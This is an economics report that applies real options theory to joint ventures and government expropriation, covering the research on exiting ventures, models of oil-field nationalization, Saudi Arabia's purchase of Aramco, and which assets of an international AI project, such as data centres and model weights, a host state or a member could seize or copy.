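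They found that American manufacturers with more international joint ventures did not generally have lower downside risk. *International Investments Don't Reduce Risk For U.S. Firms* (2000), Ohio State University's press release about the study, makes the stronger claim that among 332 firms, those with international ventures had higher downside risk. Domestic ventures were also associated with higher risk. Firms that operated in several countries were neither safer nor riskier than purely domestic ones. Leiblein attributed the results to the cost of managing and coordinating the ventures, which he thought many companies overlook when planning them.

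The evidence on multinational operations is mixed. *The risk implications of multinational enterprise*, which also covers large American companies and tries to correct for differences between firms that go abroad and those that don't, finds that multinational firms have lower downside risk and more to gain. But it studies the spread of a firm's operations across countries, so this finding isn't evidence for the prediction about joint ventures.

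How much this damages option theory depends on what the firm would have done without the venture. The carmaker risks $50 million in the battery venture, compared with $100 million if it built the plant alone and nothing if it stayed out of batteries. Kogut argues that the joint venture limits losses compared with building alone. Reuer and Leiblein compared firms with more and fewer ventures, and some of the firms with fewer ventures may have stayed out of risky businesses. A firm with many ventures could therefore be riskier than its rivals and still be safer than if it had made the same investments alone.

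However, this is little reassurance for managers who form joint ventures to make the whole company safer. The theory supports that hope only if the company would otherwise have committed more to the same business.

### How investors react when a venture changes hands

Researchers can also look for gains in how a partner's share price changes when it announces that it is buying or selling a venture. Kumar (2005), in *The value from acquiring and divesting a joint venture*, found that firms gained significantly when they sold a venture to concentrate on their main businesses, but neither gained nor lost significantly when they bought one in order to grow.

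Meschi (2005) studied 151 European sellers and found that their share prices also rose significantly around the announcement of the sale. Results for ordinary acquisitions and divestitures are a poor guide here, because Reuer (2000), in *Parent Firms across International Joint Venture Life-Cycle Stages*, found that forming and ending international ventures affected shareholders differently from what earlier evidence had shown for those deals.

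The lack of a gain from growth purchases may not count against Kogut's main prediction, which concerns these purchases. Share prices respond only to news. If the battery market is visibly booming, investors will already have raised their valuation of the carmaker, including its option to buy the rest of the plant, so they may learn little from the purchase itself. The chemical company may also have secured most of the gain through bargaining.

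We should also expect a small reaction if a partner times its purchase perfectly. A partner should hold its option until buying is worth at least as much as waiting. If it buys when the two become equal, it is no better off that day than if it had kept the option, because the gain came earlier, while the option was rising in value. Announcement returns can therefore show whether a partner acted badly, but they are a poor measure of what the option was worth to it over the life of the venture.

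Kumar also found that both buyers and sellers gained less in uncertain industries. This fits the theory well, because a partner that ends a venture gives up an option, and uncertainty makes that option more valuable. The gains were also smaller in concentrated industries.

### Why firms keep paying for failed projects

All these calculations assume that an option's holder will stop investing when the news is bad. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that firms often can't be relied on to stop. Paying for a project in ten instalments instead of one gives a firm flexibility only if it might stop before the tenth; otherwise it just spreads the cost.

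Firms find it hard to stop a project because nobody can prove that it has failed. A firm can show that a technology works by making it work, but a failed attempt shows only that it didn't work with the time and money spent so far. Likewise, if one group of customers rejects a product, another group may still want it. Adner and Levinthal contrast this with Karl Popper's account of science, in which evidence can refute a hypothesis but never prove it.

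Managers can therefore respond to bad news by changing the project's purpose, and this can easily cost more than the option is worth. In the earlier example, a $10 million trial shows whether a $100 million plant would be worth $140 million or $40 million. The firm gains $10 million on average if it stops after a bad result. Suppose the managers instead respond to a bad result by spending $10 million on each of three other possible markets, and give up only when all three fail. A bad result comes half the time, so the extra spending averages $15 million, and the firm loses $5 million on average.

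Most projects also lack an expiry date that would force a decision. Adner and Levinthal ask whether a drug company that started a research project on Monday makes a conscious choice on Tuesday to continue it. When each day's work yields a little more information, there is no obvious day to stop.

People inside the firm also have different interests. Senior executives hold many options and can accept it if one lapses. Adner and Levinthal describe the managers of a single project as "being the option", and those managers' careers may suffer if it lapses. They also know the most about the project, so executives depend on them for the information needed to close it. At one technology company, staff called projects "death row" when the firm had formally decided to end them but kept reprieving them.

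Adner and Levinthal think the real options method suits investments whose purpose is fixed in advance, such as an overseas factory or a licence, better than open-ended research. A firm can make research more like an option by setting deadlines, technical milestones and a target market at the start. But it then has to abandon projects that miss those targets, even if they have unexpectedly produced something valuable.

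Joint ventures should be among the easier investments to exit. The venture is a separate organisation, so a parent company can see what it costs and can leave without dismantling part of itself. Another firm also has to agree to keep funding it, which an internal project rarely requires. Even so, Adner and Levinthal cite Reuer and Leiblein's results and describe the evidence as mixed on how well firms manage these exits.

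### What the reply answers

McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, a response in the same journal issue, object that abandonment is only one kind of flexibility. A firm can also delay a project, expand or shrink it, or put it to a different use. On their view, an investment has option value if it creates future choices to which the firm has some privileged access, so a project with no fixed purpose has more option value than one with a fixed purpose.

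They also think that rules set at the start don't allow enough for learning. Managers know least about a project when it begins, so a firm that holds them to their first criteria ignores what they have learned since. If the trial for one battery market fails but shows a good chance of success in another, the firm should continue the project.

In the example, another $10 million trial is worth running if it has more than a 25% chance of finding a use that makes the plant worth $140 million, because success would gain the firm $40 million. McGrath and colleagues are therefore right that continuing after bad news can be rational, and that a rule always forbidding it would be too strict. But the managers who want to continue are usually the ones who estimate the chance, and they have a strong incentive to put it above 25%. Adner and Levinthal's objection is about that estimate, and pointing out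 that a project has other possible uses doesn't answer it.

McGrath and colleagues respond to this problem by arguing that firms can learn to stop. They list measures from research on failing projects, such as replacing the project's leader, putting different people in charge of starting and evaluating projects, publicly limiting the budget and making failure less threatening to those involved. A study of the automated baggage system at Denver's airport found that winding down a troubled project took several steps, only one of which involved comparing the project with earlier expectations. So firms have more ways to stop than the fixed criteria that Adner and Levinthal emphasise.

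McGrath and colleagues describe a company that planned to offer wireless services in public places using Bluetooth. The team first proposed a large investment that the company couldn't have recovered. After McGrath became involved, the team decided to start with small markets where customers would pay for what the technology could already do. The company later folded the project into an existing business and closed the separate venture, which McGrath and colleagues say was easier because less money was at stake. This is only one case, and it is unusual because an expert on real options was advising the team.

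McGrath and colleagues also concede in their reply that firms don't act as single decision-makers and that unwarranted hope is a serious problem. They attribute several famous corporate failures, including the satellite telephone company Iridium, to managers who didn't apply options reasoning in a disciplined way. This defends the theory as advice but weakens it as a description of how firms behave. If firms that fail to stop aren't using options reasoning, their failures can't count against the theory, but one also can't assume that an ordinary firm with a joint venture will behave like the holder of an option.

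### When waiting to leave makes sense

A late exit can be reasonable because uncertainty makes waiting more valuable. Damaraju (2008), in *Divestment as a Real Option*, found that firms were less likely to sell a business unit when its environment was more uncertain. This held when uncertainty was rising but not when it was falling.

One would expect this of firms that are waiting for information, but one would expect roughly the same of managers who don't want to admit failure, since it is easier to argue for another year when nobody can be sure how the market will develop. Telling the two apart requires looking at businesses whose prospects have become clearly bad. Firms that were waiting for information should then leave promptly, while managers who are protecting their project will find a new reason to stay.

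A firm can leave a business in stages by selling part of a unit now and deciding about the rest later. Damaraju, Barney and Makhija (2015), in *Real options in divestment alternatives*, found that under uncertainty, staged divestment creates less valuable options than either keeping the unit or selling all of it. For a firm entering a new business, by contrast, moving in stages is a sensible compromise.

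This may be because a firm that sells half of a unit and keeps half gets the average of what it would have got from keeping everything and from selling everything, minus the cost of sharing control. That can't be more than it would have got from the better of those two options. Selling in stages is better only if something useful happens between the stages, for instance if the buyer learns to run the business and will then pay more for the rest. Kogut thought this might be the case with Westinghouse and ABB. Damaraju and colleagues studied business units in general, so their result doesn't rule out such cases, but it suggests that a firm should have a specific reason for using a joint venture to exit slowly.

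### Describing firms and advising them

There is better evidence on how firms enter ventures and buy out partners than on how they leave. But Adner and Levinthal point out that gradual investment isn't enough to show that a firm is using an option, since the firm may just learn slowly or find rapid expansion expensive. They propose looking at abandonment instead, and predict that firms that manage their projects as options will abandon more of them, and abandon them earlier, than other firms. Fifteen years later, in the review *Real options theory in international business*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2019) still saw a need for studies that test predictions unique to option theory.

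The theory can be good advice even if firms don't already follow it. Trigeorgis and Reuer note that firms tend to be biased against uncertain investments, because standard valuation methods ignore the value of being able to change course. Options reasoning can correct this bias, but it can also harm a firm that is bad at abandoning investments.

Suppose the plant in the trial example could be worth $180 million or nothing, instead of $140 million or $40 million. For a firm that stops after a bad result, the greater uncertainty raises the project's value from $10 million to $30 million. A firm that builds the plant whatever the trial shows loses $20 million on average in both cases. If such a firm uses the option calculation, it will overestimate the project's value by more when the project is more uncertain.

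A firm therefore needs to decide how it will stop a venture before it relies on the value of being able to stop. Trigeorgis and Reuer recommend assigning people to watch for events that should trigger a decision, and rewarding managers in a way that doesn't discourage them from acting on those events. Joint venture partners can also write some of these safeguards into their agreement. They can require a new vote for each stage of funding, so that the venture ends unless someone makes the case for continuing. They can also allow a partner to use a put only on certain dates, which gives the put something like the expiry date that most real options lack.

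## Nationalization as an option held by the host government

Partners can rely on the safeguards in a joint venture agreement because they can sue one another, but a government can change the law under which they would sue. The host state therefore has a takeover option, meaning it can nationalize the venture's assets later if doing so becomes worthwhile.

### How it differs from a call in a contract

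Unlike the carmaker in the battery venture, a host government doesn't need its partners to grant it the option. Partners who foresee nationalization can ask for better terms or stay out of the venture, but they can't remove the option by refusing to sign a clause.

A contract sets the exercise price of a call option, or a method for calculating it, whereas a government that nationalizes a venture decides for itself how much to offer. The former owners may spend years in court or arbitration trying to get more.

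A government that takes over a business can still lose a lot beyond what it pays the owners. The owners' home governments may retaliate, engineers who know how to run the business may leave, and other investors may avoid the country. These losses can't be worked out from a contract, and they can change with the political situation even if the business stays the same.

A government cannot credibly give up its option to nationalize a venture. While a company can sell its call option back to its partner or let it expire, a government can only promise never to nationalize, and it or its successor can break that promise once the venture is valuable.

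### Pricing the option on an oil field

Clark (2003), in *Pricing the Cost of Expropriation Risk*, models a government's decision to expropriate as an American-style call option, which its holder can exercise at any time before it expires. He measures the cost of this risk to the firm as the value of an insurance policy that would repay all its losses from expropriation. The government's option and the firm's cost need separate calculations because the government decides when to expropriate based on its own gain, which can be much smaller than the firm's loss.

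Schwartz and Trolle (2008), in *Pricing expropriation risk in natural resource contracts*, describe Clark's model and an earlier one by Mahajan (1990) as highly stylized, because both simplify the uncertainty enough to get an exact formula. Their own model simulates thousands of possible paths for the oil price, using estimates from futures and options traded between 1990 and 2006. The government's payoff from seizing an oil field is

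max(G − T − K₁ − K₂, 0)

Here G is the present value of the field's future profits under a state-run company, and T is the present value of the taxes the government would have collected from the private firm. K₁ is the compensation, and K₂ is the damage to the rest of the economy when investors lose confidence. At each date, the government compares this payoff with the value of waiting, as a joint venture partner does when deciding whether to buy.

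In one example, an oil field produces 10 million barrels a year for ten years. The private firm spends $10 to produce a barrel, and a state-run company would spend $15. The government taxes the firm's profits at 60%. If it seizes the field, it pays $50 million for each year of production left and suffers $1 billion in reputational damage.

If the price stays at $78 a barrel, the government collects $40.80 in tax on each barrel but would make $63 by running the field itself, so a takeover gains it $22.20 a barrel. At the example's 5% interest rate, that gain is worth about $1.75 billion over ten years, which exceeds the $1.5 billion in costs. With only five years left, the gain falls to about $980 million and the costs fall only to $1.25 billion, so the takeover would lose money.

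Schwartz and Trolle applied the model to market conditions on three dates.

| Date | Oil price per barrel | Value of the option to the government | Change in the field's value to the firm | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1990 | $41.26 | $0.55 million | −0.3% | $0.42 million |
| December 1998 | $10.62 | $0.05 million | −0.1% | $0.14 million |
| April 2006 | $78.03 | $159 million | −50% | $825 million |

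Oil cost almost four times as much in October 1990 as in December 1998, but the option to nationalize was worth very little on both dates. The 1990 price was a spike during the Gulf crisis, and futures prices were far lower, so a government that seized the field could have expected much lower profits in the following years. In April 2006, by contrast, the market expected high prices to last.

In the 2006 figures, the option to nationalize adds $159 million to the field's value for the government and takes $985 million from the firm. The difference is lost to the state company's higher production costs and the damage to the country's reputation. In the battery venture, by contrast, where the carmaker held options on the chemical company's half, one partner's gain equalled the other's loss.

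More volatile oil prices make the government's option to nationalize more valuable, as with other options. But Schwartz and Trolle find that when oil is already expensive, greater volatility can reduce the firm's loss, because the government may become less likely to seize the field. The expected waste is greatest when a seizure would do moderate damage to the government's reputation. If the damage would be slight, the government will probably seize the field but waste little by doing so, and if it would be severe, a seizure is unlikely.

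The $1 billion for reputational damage is an assumption. Schwartz and Trolle call it the hardest number to estimate, and their results change considerably when it is changed. The model is therefore better suited to identifying what makes a takeover more tempting than to predicting whether a particular government will carry one out.

### A simple rule for a host that is also a partner

In the oil models, the government taxes a private firm, but in a joint venture between states, the host would also own a share. The following rule is this report's own simplification for that case.

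The partners invest I in total, and the host has a share s of both the investment and the venture's value, x. If the host seizes the venture, it keeps only a fraction r of that value, because it loses the partners' know-how. It repays a fraction κ of what they invested and bears a penalty P, which covers retaliation and lost future investment. If it leaves the venture alone, it gets sx. The host therefore gains by seizing when

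rx − κ(1 − s)I − P > sx

As long as r is greater than s, this means that x must exceed

(P + κ(1 − s)I) / (r − s)

Suppose the venture costs $100 million and the host owns 40%. If the host seized the venture and ran it alone, it would keep 80% of the value and face a $60 million penalty. If it pays no compensation, it gains by seizing once the venture is worth more than $150 million. If it repays the partners' $60 million investment, the threshold rises to $300 million.

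The host's dependence on its partners can protect them as well as compensation does. If the host could keep only 60% of the project's value after seizing it, the threshold for seizure would be $300 million even without compensation. If it could keep 40% or less, it would never gain by seizing the project, because it already gets 40% without doing so.

The fraction r isn't always below 1. ISEP, an energy policy research programme at Johns Hopkins University, notes that private firms may hide their true costs and profits, and that a government can learn more about these by taking control. But state operation tends to be less efficient, so the government may get a larger share of a smaller total.

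The rule assumes that the government decides on seizure once, on one date. If the government could also wait, the threshold for seizure would be higher, as it is for a partner deciding when to buy.

### Why the partners may stay out

Suppose the same venture will turn out to be worth $400 million, $100 million or $20 million. The table shows the payoffs, in millions of dollars, if the host pays no compensation.

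| Value of the venture | Chance | Host's payoff if it doesn't seize | Host's payoff if it seizes | Partners' payoff if the host doesn't seize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20% | 160 | 260 | 240 |
| 100 | 50% | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 20 | 30% | 8 | −44 | 12 |

The host seizes the venture only if it is worth $400 million. That happens one time in five, but the partners need that outcome to make up for the bad ones. They would get an average of $81.6 million for their $60 million investment if the host never seized the venture, but the possibility of seizure lowers that average to $33.6 million.

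The partners will therefore stay out unless someone pays them at least $26.4 million to join. The host could afford this, because it expects to gain $34.4 million from the venture after contributing $40 million, and would have $8 million left. But it would gain $14.4 million if it could convincingly promise not to seize the venture, because the partners would then join without a payment.

The takeover option makes the host worse off if the partners see it coming. Once the venture exists, the option is worth $20 million to the host but costs the partners $48 million, and they demand enough in advance to make joining worthwhile. The $28 million difference is what seizure wastes on average, because the host seizes the venture in one case in five, and doing so destroys $80 million of the venture's value and brings the $60 million penalty.

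Schwartz and Trolle also conclude that an oil company that fears expropriation bids less for a lease, so the government pays for the risk. In April 2006, the field in their example would have been worth $4.94 billion to the government and the firm together if the government couldn't seize it, and $4.12 billion if it could.

The argument depends on the partners foreseeing the seizure. If they think the host would never do it, they will join without a payment and the host will gain the full $34.4 million. A host that plans a takeover therefore has a reason to look trustworthy until the venture succeeds. Perotti and Cherian's *Option Pricing and Foreign Investment under Political Risk* models an opportunistic government that times its change of policy to attract more capital first, and investors in the model generally see less risk the longer the government keeps to its policy. Years of good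 behaviour are some evidence that a government is reliable, but an opportunistic one might also behave well for years.

### Compensation at cost and at current value

Requiring the host to repay what the partners invested may not fully protect them. In the example, the host would still seize the venture when it was worth $400 million, because it would keep $200 million after paying the compensation and the penalty, compared with $160 million from its own share. The partners would get $45.6 million on average, still less than their $60 million.

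Compensation that only returns the partners' investment is a poor deal in a risky business, because they bear the full loss if the venture fails and make no profit if it succeeds. The results for each kind of compensation are as follows, in millions of dollars.

| Compensation after a seizure | Does the host seize at 400? | Partners' average payoff | Payment they need to join | Host's gain after that payment |
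|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 33.6 | 26.4 | 8.0 |
| The partners' costs | Yes | 45.6 | 14.4 | 8.0 |
| The current value of their share | No | 81.6 | 0 | 14.4 |

Repaying the partners' costs doesn't help the host in this example, because the host spends on compensation later what it saves on the payment at the start. The waste is the same as long as the seizure goes ahead. Repayment would help if the venture might be worth, say, $200 million, because the host would seize it at that value if it paid nothing, but not if it had to repay the partners.

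If the host has to pay the current value of the partners' share, it has no reason to seize the venture merely to get their money. It gains only if the venture is worth more in its hands by a margin that covers the penalty, so that

(r − 1)x > P

If the venture is worth $400 million and the penalty is $60 million, r must be greater than 1.15. This is close to the condition for an ordinary buyout, where the buyer must value the venture more than the seller does. The partners would lose nothing in such a takeover.

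Current value is hard to determine, though. Even if the partners' share had a market price, the threat of nationalization would already have lowered it. If everyone expected the host to seize the venture without paying, a share worth $240 million in a secure venture might sell for almost nothing. Compensation has to reflect what the share would be worth without that threat, and someone other than the host has to set the amount.

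### Giving the host more of a success

The agreement could instead give the host a larger share when the venture does well. In the example, a seizure would give the host $260 million out of $400 million, or 65%. If its agreed share were 65% when the venture did well and 40% otherwise, the host would gain nothing by seizing the venture. The partners would get $61.6 million on average and be willing to join, and the host would gain $34.4 million without damaging the venture.

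Taxes can likewise deter expropriation in the oil industry. Schwartz and Trolle find that where seizure would do little damage to a government's reputation, the firm does best with a profit tax of around 70%, because a lower tax would make expropriation too tempting. They also compare a profit tax with a royalty, which is a tax on the oil's sale price. Even if the two are worth the same to the government on average, a royalty brings in less when oil is expensive, so it gives the government a stronger reason to seize the field then.

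If a higher tax is so much less wasteful, it's hard to see why any government would nationalize an oil company when the oil price rises. Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin discuss this puzzle on the economics website VoxEU, pointing out that the government is both a party to the tax agreement and the only authority that would enforce it.

In the example above, once the partners have spent their $60 million, they would rather keep 20% of a $400 million venture than lose it all. The host can therefore demand 80% by threatening to seize the venture. The partners' average payoff would then be $49.6 million, so they wouldn't join if they expected this. The 65% share protects them only if the host won't reopen the agreement.

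Firms can discourage expropriation by delaying some of their investment, because a government that seizes a half-built project loses the money that would have paid for the rest. FREE Policy Briefs' *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* (2022) reports that oil and gas firms responded to more frequent expropriations by moving investment and tax payments to later years. Later tax payments give the government another reason to wait. But delaying investment means the project takes longer to produce anything, and the protection ends when the last stage is complete.

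Even a well-designed contract may not prevent every seizure, because the firm may not know how large a penalty the government expects. In the example, a host that expected a $200 million penalty wouldn't seize a venture worth $400 million even if its share were only 40%. A host that expected a $60 million penalty would need a 65% share not to seize it, and both hosts would claim to need 65%. *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, which uses fiscal data on 2,468 oil agreements in 38 countries, finds that even the best possible contracts lead to some expropriations when firms lack this information.

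### Oil prices and nationalizations

If governments follow something like the seizure rule, they should nationalize oil companies more often when oil is expensive. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) tested this with nationalizations worldwide from 1960 to 2006 and found that governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high and when political institutions were weak.

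Their VoxEU article, on an earlier version of the study with data up to 2002, counts 73 nationalizations. Most took place in the 1970s, when oil was very expensive, and there were almost none in the 1980s and 1990s, after the price fell. They resumed when the price rose again in the 2000s. The study measures the price against its long-term trend, much as Kogut measured unexpected growth in the markets of the joint ventures he studied.

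Weak institutions here mean few constraints on a country's leaders, or little democracy. The relationship holds when the study compares each country with itself at different times, so it isn't just that countries with unaccountable leaders happen to have oil that is easy to seize. Such leaders might have a lower P in the seizure rule because they care less about investment that would arrive after they leave office.

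The price result fits the option account, but it is less certain than 73 cases might suggest. Every country faces roughly the same oil price in a given year, so the study covers only a few separate booms. Comparing each country with itself doesn't remove the effects of other worldwide changes during the same boom. In the 1970s, governments also copied one another's nationalizations, and the producing countries helped to push up the price. The return of nationalizations in the 2000s is valuable evidence because it came three decades later, in different political conditions.

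The result also doesn't show that governments put any value on waiting. Guriev and colleagues explain the result with a model in which a government weighs what it could take now against the future benefits of keeping an efficient company in the country. A high price increases what it could take now. A government could make that comparison every year without thinking of its power to nationalize as an asset worth holding.

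During the second boom, the Russian state gas company Gazprom gained control of the Sakhalin-2 project in December 2006. Shell had to sell it a stake of 50% plus one share after a state environmental agency threatened to withdraw the project's licence. According to FREE Policy Briefs, most observers saw this as a textbook case of a government exploiting an investment that the company could no longer take back. Such cases are also hard to study because a sale under pressure may look like an ordinary buyout in the records.

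### Saudi Arabia's purchase of Aramco

The Arabian American Oil Company, or Aramco, produced Saudi Arabia's oil for four American owners: Exxon, Mobil, Texaco and Standard Oil of California (later Chevron). Saudi Arabia bought the company in stages, so the case is a closer parallel to a joint venture than an overnight seizure would be.

From the late 1960s, the Saudi oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, argued for "participation", meaning that the government would buy into Aramco and share in running it. One attraction was that the government, as a shareholder, would "get to know the shareholders' problems intimately", according to Aramco's former chief executive, Frank Jungers, quoted in *Energy to the World*, a history published by the company (McMurray, 2024). This is much like a firm taking a first stake in a venture to learn the business.

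The owners at first offered 20%, far less than the half that Yamani wanted, according to Arab News. The two sides settled on 25% from January 1973, rising to 51% by 1982. Resources' *International Oil* reports that the price depended on the book value of the assets, roughly what the owners had spent on them minus depreciation. It included some allowance for inflation but nothing for the profits the owners would have made from future production. In *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Irwin to President Nixon*, John Irwin called this compensation "not generous" but "not confiscatory".

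The agreement didn't last long. Between October 1973 and January 1974, the price of Saudi Arabia's main grade of oil rose from $3.01 to $11.65 a barrel. Yamani said in December 1973 that even 51% was not satisfactory, and in 1974 the government's share rose to 60%. The government signed an agreement to buy the rest in 1980, with financial effect from 1976.

The timing of the 1974 increase is what one would expect from the holder of an option, and so is the low price relative to Aramco's profits. Time's *Shadow over Aramco* reports that the first 25% cost more than $500 million, and that Aramco produced 7.3 million barrels a day at a profit of more than 50 cents each. At the same rate, the other 75% would have cost about $1.5 billion and earned about $1 billion a year, so the government would have recovered the price in about a year and a half.

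Those profits were small compared with what the government already received. Its taxes and royalties had reached $7 a barrel, more than 90% of the money left after production costs. In Schwartz and Trolle's model, a government with such a large share has little reason to expropriate. The purchase still made financial sense because book value was so low, which shows how much compensation at cost can matter to a buyer. The price the government paid for the last 40% is unclear. Time's *New Boss at Aramco* reported that the participants wouldn't discuss it when the two sides met in Florida to negotiate a complete buyout.

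Yamani was calling for participation when oil cost less than $2 a barrel and had hardly changed in price for a decade, so money doesn't explain why the process began when it did. Other producing countries were a more immediate influence. Algeria took 51% of French oil operations in 1971, and Libya and Iraq nationalized foreign companies soon afterwards. McMurray quotes Yamani's warning that Saudi Arabia could not resist the trend alone. Yamani preferred participation partly because he feared that nationalized companies would compete to sell as much oil as possible and bring down the price.

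The same influence is visible in 1974, when Saudi Arabia took 60% of Aramco after Kuwait announced in December 1973 that it would take 60% of its main oil company. According to McMurray, the Saudi government considered this a reasonable compromise at a time when other producers wanted complete nationalization. The companies had long worried that governments would outbid one another. The State Department's *Intelligence Note Prepared in the Bureau of Intelligence and Research* describes how Iran demanded changes to its deal because Yamani claimed to have got one four times better.

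The October 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours makes the two explanations hard to separate, because it contributed to the jump in the oil price and also increased the political pressure on Arab governments to take control from American companies. A study that recorded only the price and the date of the takeover would attribute some of the war's effect to the price.

The risks of moving too fast also differed by country. Irwin's memorandum notes that Iraq had been living under austerity since it nationalized its northern oilfields, whereas Libya had more than $3 billion in foreign reserves and could afford a confrontation. For Saudi Arabia, the main risk was probably to its security. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Saudi Arabia to the Department of State* says that the Saudi government still felt vulnerable to attack, and may have worried that the United States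 would have less economic interest in the country as the Saudi share of Aramco grew.

This may help explain why Saudi Arabia took years to finish a purchase that looked so profitable. The government also went slowly because it still needed the company's staff. In 1972, Saudis headed only four of Aramco's 44 departments. Jungers pushed for more Saudi managers, partly because he expected the government's stake to increase the demand for them. After the final purchase, the government kept Aramco on to manage the business, and the company maintained close ties with its former owners. All this raised r in the seizure rule. The 1972 agreement had a similar effect on sales. The government had little experience of selling oil itself, and the agreement required the companies to buy back as much of its oil as it wished.

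Even before it owned most of the company, Saudi Arabia also benefited from being able to nationalize Aramco. During the war, Arab producers stopped oil shipments to the United States, and Aramco carried out the embargo even though it was still 75% American-owned. American senators accused it of disloyalty. Jungers later said that the company had complied under the threat of complete nationalization. If so, the government benefited from the threat without having to carry it out, though Aramco might have obeyed a direct government order anyway.

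## Which AI assets a government could take over, and by what right

No one can move an oil field out of the country, and only one company at a time can pump it. Some of an AI project's assets, such as its data centres, are similar. But its most valuable product may be its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with access to the weights can copy them like any other file.

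The table compares the main assets using the terms of the seizure rule. Its entries are inferred from that rule, not from past seizures.

| Asset | Who could take it | Value without the partners | Do the partners lose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and power | The host state | High, if the host can run them | Yes |
| Installed chips | The host state | High at first, then falling each year | Yes |
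| Model weights | Any member with access | High at first, then falling as better models appear | No, but they lose exclusive use |
| Staff and know-how | Nobody by force, though members can hire staff | Depends on who stays | They lose the staff but keep what they have learned |
| Future chips and updates | Only whoever controls the supply | None if the suppliers refuse | No, the host may lose them instead |

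### Data centres and the chips inside them

A state can take over a data centre on its territory by changing the law or sending in the police. It may not need to, because it can also put pressure on the owner through its control of permits and often electricity. In the Sakhalin-2 case, the sale followed a threat to the project's licence. A host state could likewise demand first use of the machines without changing who owns them.

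The building and its grid connection last for decades and can serve other customers, but the chips lose value quickly. Law Insider's *End of the operations of the EuroHPC supercomputer Clause Samples* reproduces a sample contract for European supercomputers that depreciates the machine evenly over five years. On that schedule, chips that cost $100 million have a book value of $40 million after three years. Their market price may be higher if chips are scarce, but a host that waits to see whether the project succeeds before taking them over will usually get older hardware.

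Taking the hardware also gives the host little of the gain from a success, because the chips that trained an extraordinary model are worth no more than the same chips elsewhere. Compensation equal to what the project spent may therefore be close to fair for a data centre, but it could be a small fraction of what the weights are worth. A government that only wants chips can usually buy them, so the gain from a takeover has to come mainly from the model and the ability to improve it.

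### Staff and the supply of new chips

A host government can't nationalize engineers. It can offer them more money or stop its own citizens from leaving, but foreign staff may go home. Saudi Arabia could keep Aramco running after taking it over because the company stayed on to manage the business. An AI project might lose more than Aramco did if the people who know how to train the next model leave.

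Know-how is easier to share than staff. An engineer can work for only one project at a time, but when she explains a training method to a new employer, her old colleagues still know it. A member that sends its own engineers to the project therefore gains know-how that it keeps no matter who takes over the building.

The project also needs new chips, spare parts and software updates. The host can't seize these in advance, and partners that control them can cut off supply. Suppose half of the project's value comes from its current model and half from later models. If the host seized the project and kept 90% of the first half but, without new chips or foreign staff, only 20% of the second, it would keep 55% of the total value.

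For the host with a 40% share in the earlier example, keeping 55% instead of 80% raises the threshold for a seizure without compensation from $150 million to $400 million. This protection disappears if the host controls the supply of chips, because then only the host can cut off the others.

### Copying the weights

A member could copy the weights without seizing anything if its engineers have access to them or the project runs the model in a data centre on its territory. The venture would still have the original and could carry on, so the other partners would lose only their exclusive use of the model. That may be most of what they paid for, though, if they are competing for military or commercial advantage.

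The seizure rule has to change for this case. Let x be the value of the venture and s the member's share, as before. A copy is worth qx to the member, and it lowers the value of the venture by dx because others can no longer count on being the only users. If P is the penalty the member expects, it gains by copying when

qx − sdx > P

Suppose a copy is worth 30% of the venture's value to any member, copying lowers the venture's value by 20%, and the penalty for copying is $60 million. A member that owns 10% gains by copying once the venture is worth more than about $214 million. For a member that owns 40%, the threshold is about $273 million, because that member bears more of the loss in the venture's value.

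So members other than the host can have something like a takeover option, and a small stake may make them more willing to use it. How much they would gain depends on what they can do with the copy. A small state without enough chips to run the model, or engineers to adapt it, might get far less than 30% of the value.

The penalty also determines when a member should copy the model. If it can copy in secret, it has no reason to wait, since it can copy the next version too. If its partners would find out and expel it, it would lose access to later versions, so it should wait until the model is good enough to rely on without updates, or until it expects to lose its place anyway. Copying closely resembles exercising a call option only when it would lead to expulsion, because the member's future in the venture is then part of what it gives up for the model.

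Copying is also hard to reverse. A court can order a government to return a building, but if a government promises to delete a file, its partners can't easily check that no other copy exists.

The partners therefore have to decide who keeps copies of the model. If the host has the only copy, it can deprive the other members of the model by seizing the data centre. Giving every member a copy prevents this, but also lets each of them leave and use the model alone. Encryption can help if no single member holds the key. However, the chips need the weights in usable form to run the model, so the state that controls the building may still have a better chance than the others of extracting them.

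### Rights that governments hold now

Governments have also acquired specific rights over companies and computers, including calls, puts and vetoes. A veto lets a government stop someone else's decision. A seizure power would go further and let it take an asset without the owner's agreement.

| Arrangement | Main right | Type |
|---|---|---|
| US stake in the chipmaker Intel | To buy more shares if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories business | Conditional call |
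| US interest in the Thacker Pass lithium venture | To obtain 5% for almost nothing, and later ask General Motors to buy it or swap it | Call and limited put |
| US golden share in the steelmaker U.S. Steel | To block plant closures and moves abroad | Veto |
| European jointly owned supercomputers | To transfer an ageing machine to the centre that hosts it | Agreed transfer |
| European "AI gigafactories" | To block a change of control or a move outside the EU | Veto |

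All of these rights exist in signed agreements or in law, but none gives a government ownership of the weights of a leading AI model. Forethought's plan for the United States to hold 52% of an international developer is only a proposal.

### Intel's conditional warrant

In August 2025, the US government agreed to pay Intel $8.9 billion under two existing programmes in return for shares. Intel put the stake at 9.9% and said it would come without a board seat or special rights to information. The government must vote as Intel's board recommends, except on certain matters, such as a proposal that would seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government.

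Intel's *Form 8-K* of August 22, 2025 also describes a warrant, a call option that a company issues on its own shares. The warrant lets the government buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's stake in its chip-making foundry business falls below 51%. It expires five years after the deal closed.

If Intel sold control of the foundry when Intel's shares traded at $30, the government could buy shares worth $7.2 billion for $4.8 billion. The $2.4 billion gain would come largely at the expense of the other shareholders, which gives Intel's management a reason to keep the foundry, or at least to demand a higher price for it.

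The warrant would be a poor way to take over the foundry. It lets the government buy shares in Intel, but only after Intel has given up majority ownership of the foundry. Even if the government bought all these extra shares, it would own less than a sixth of Intel. Although the warrant is formally a call option, it works more like a penalty that discourages a sale.

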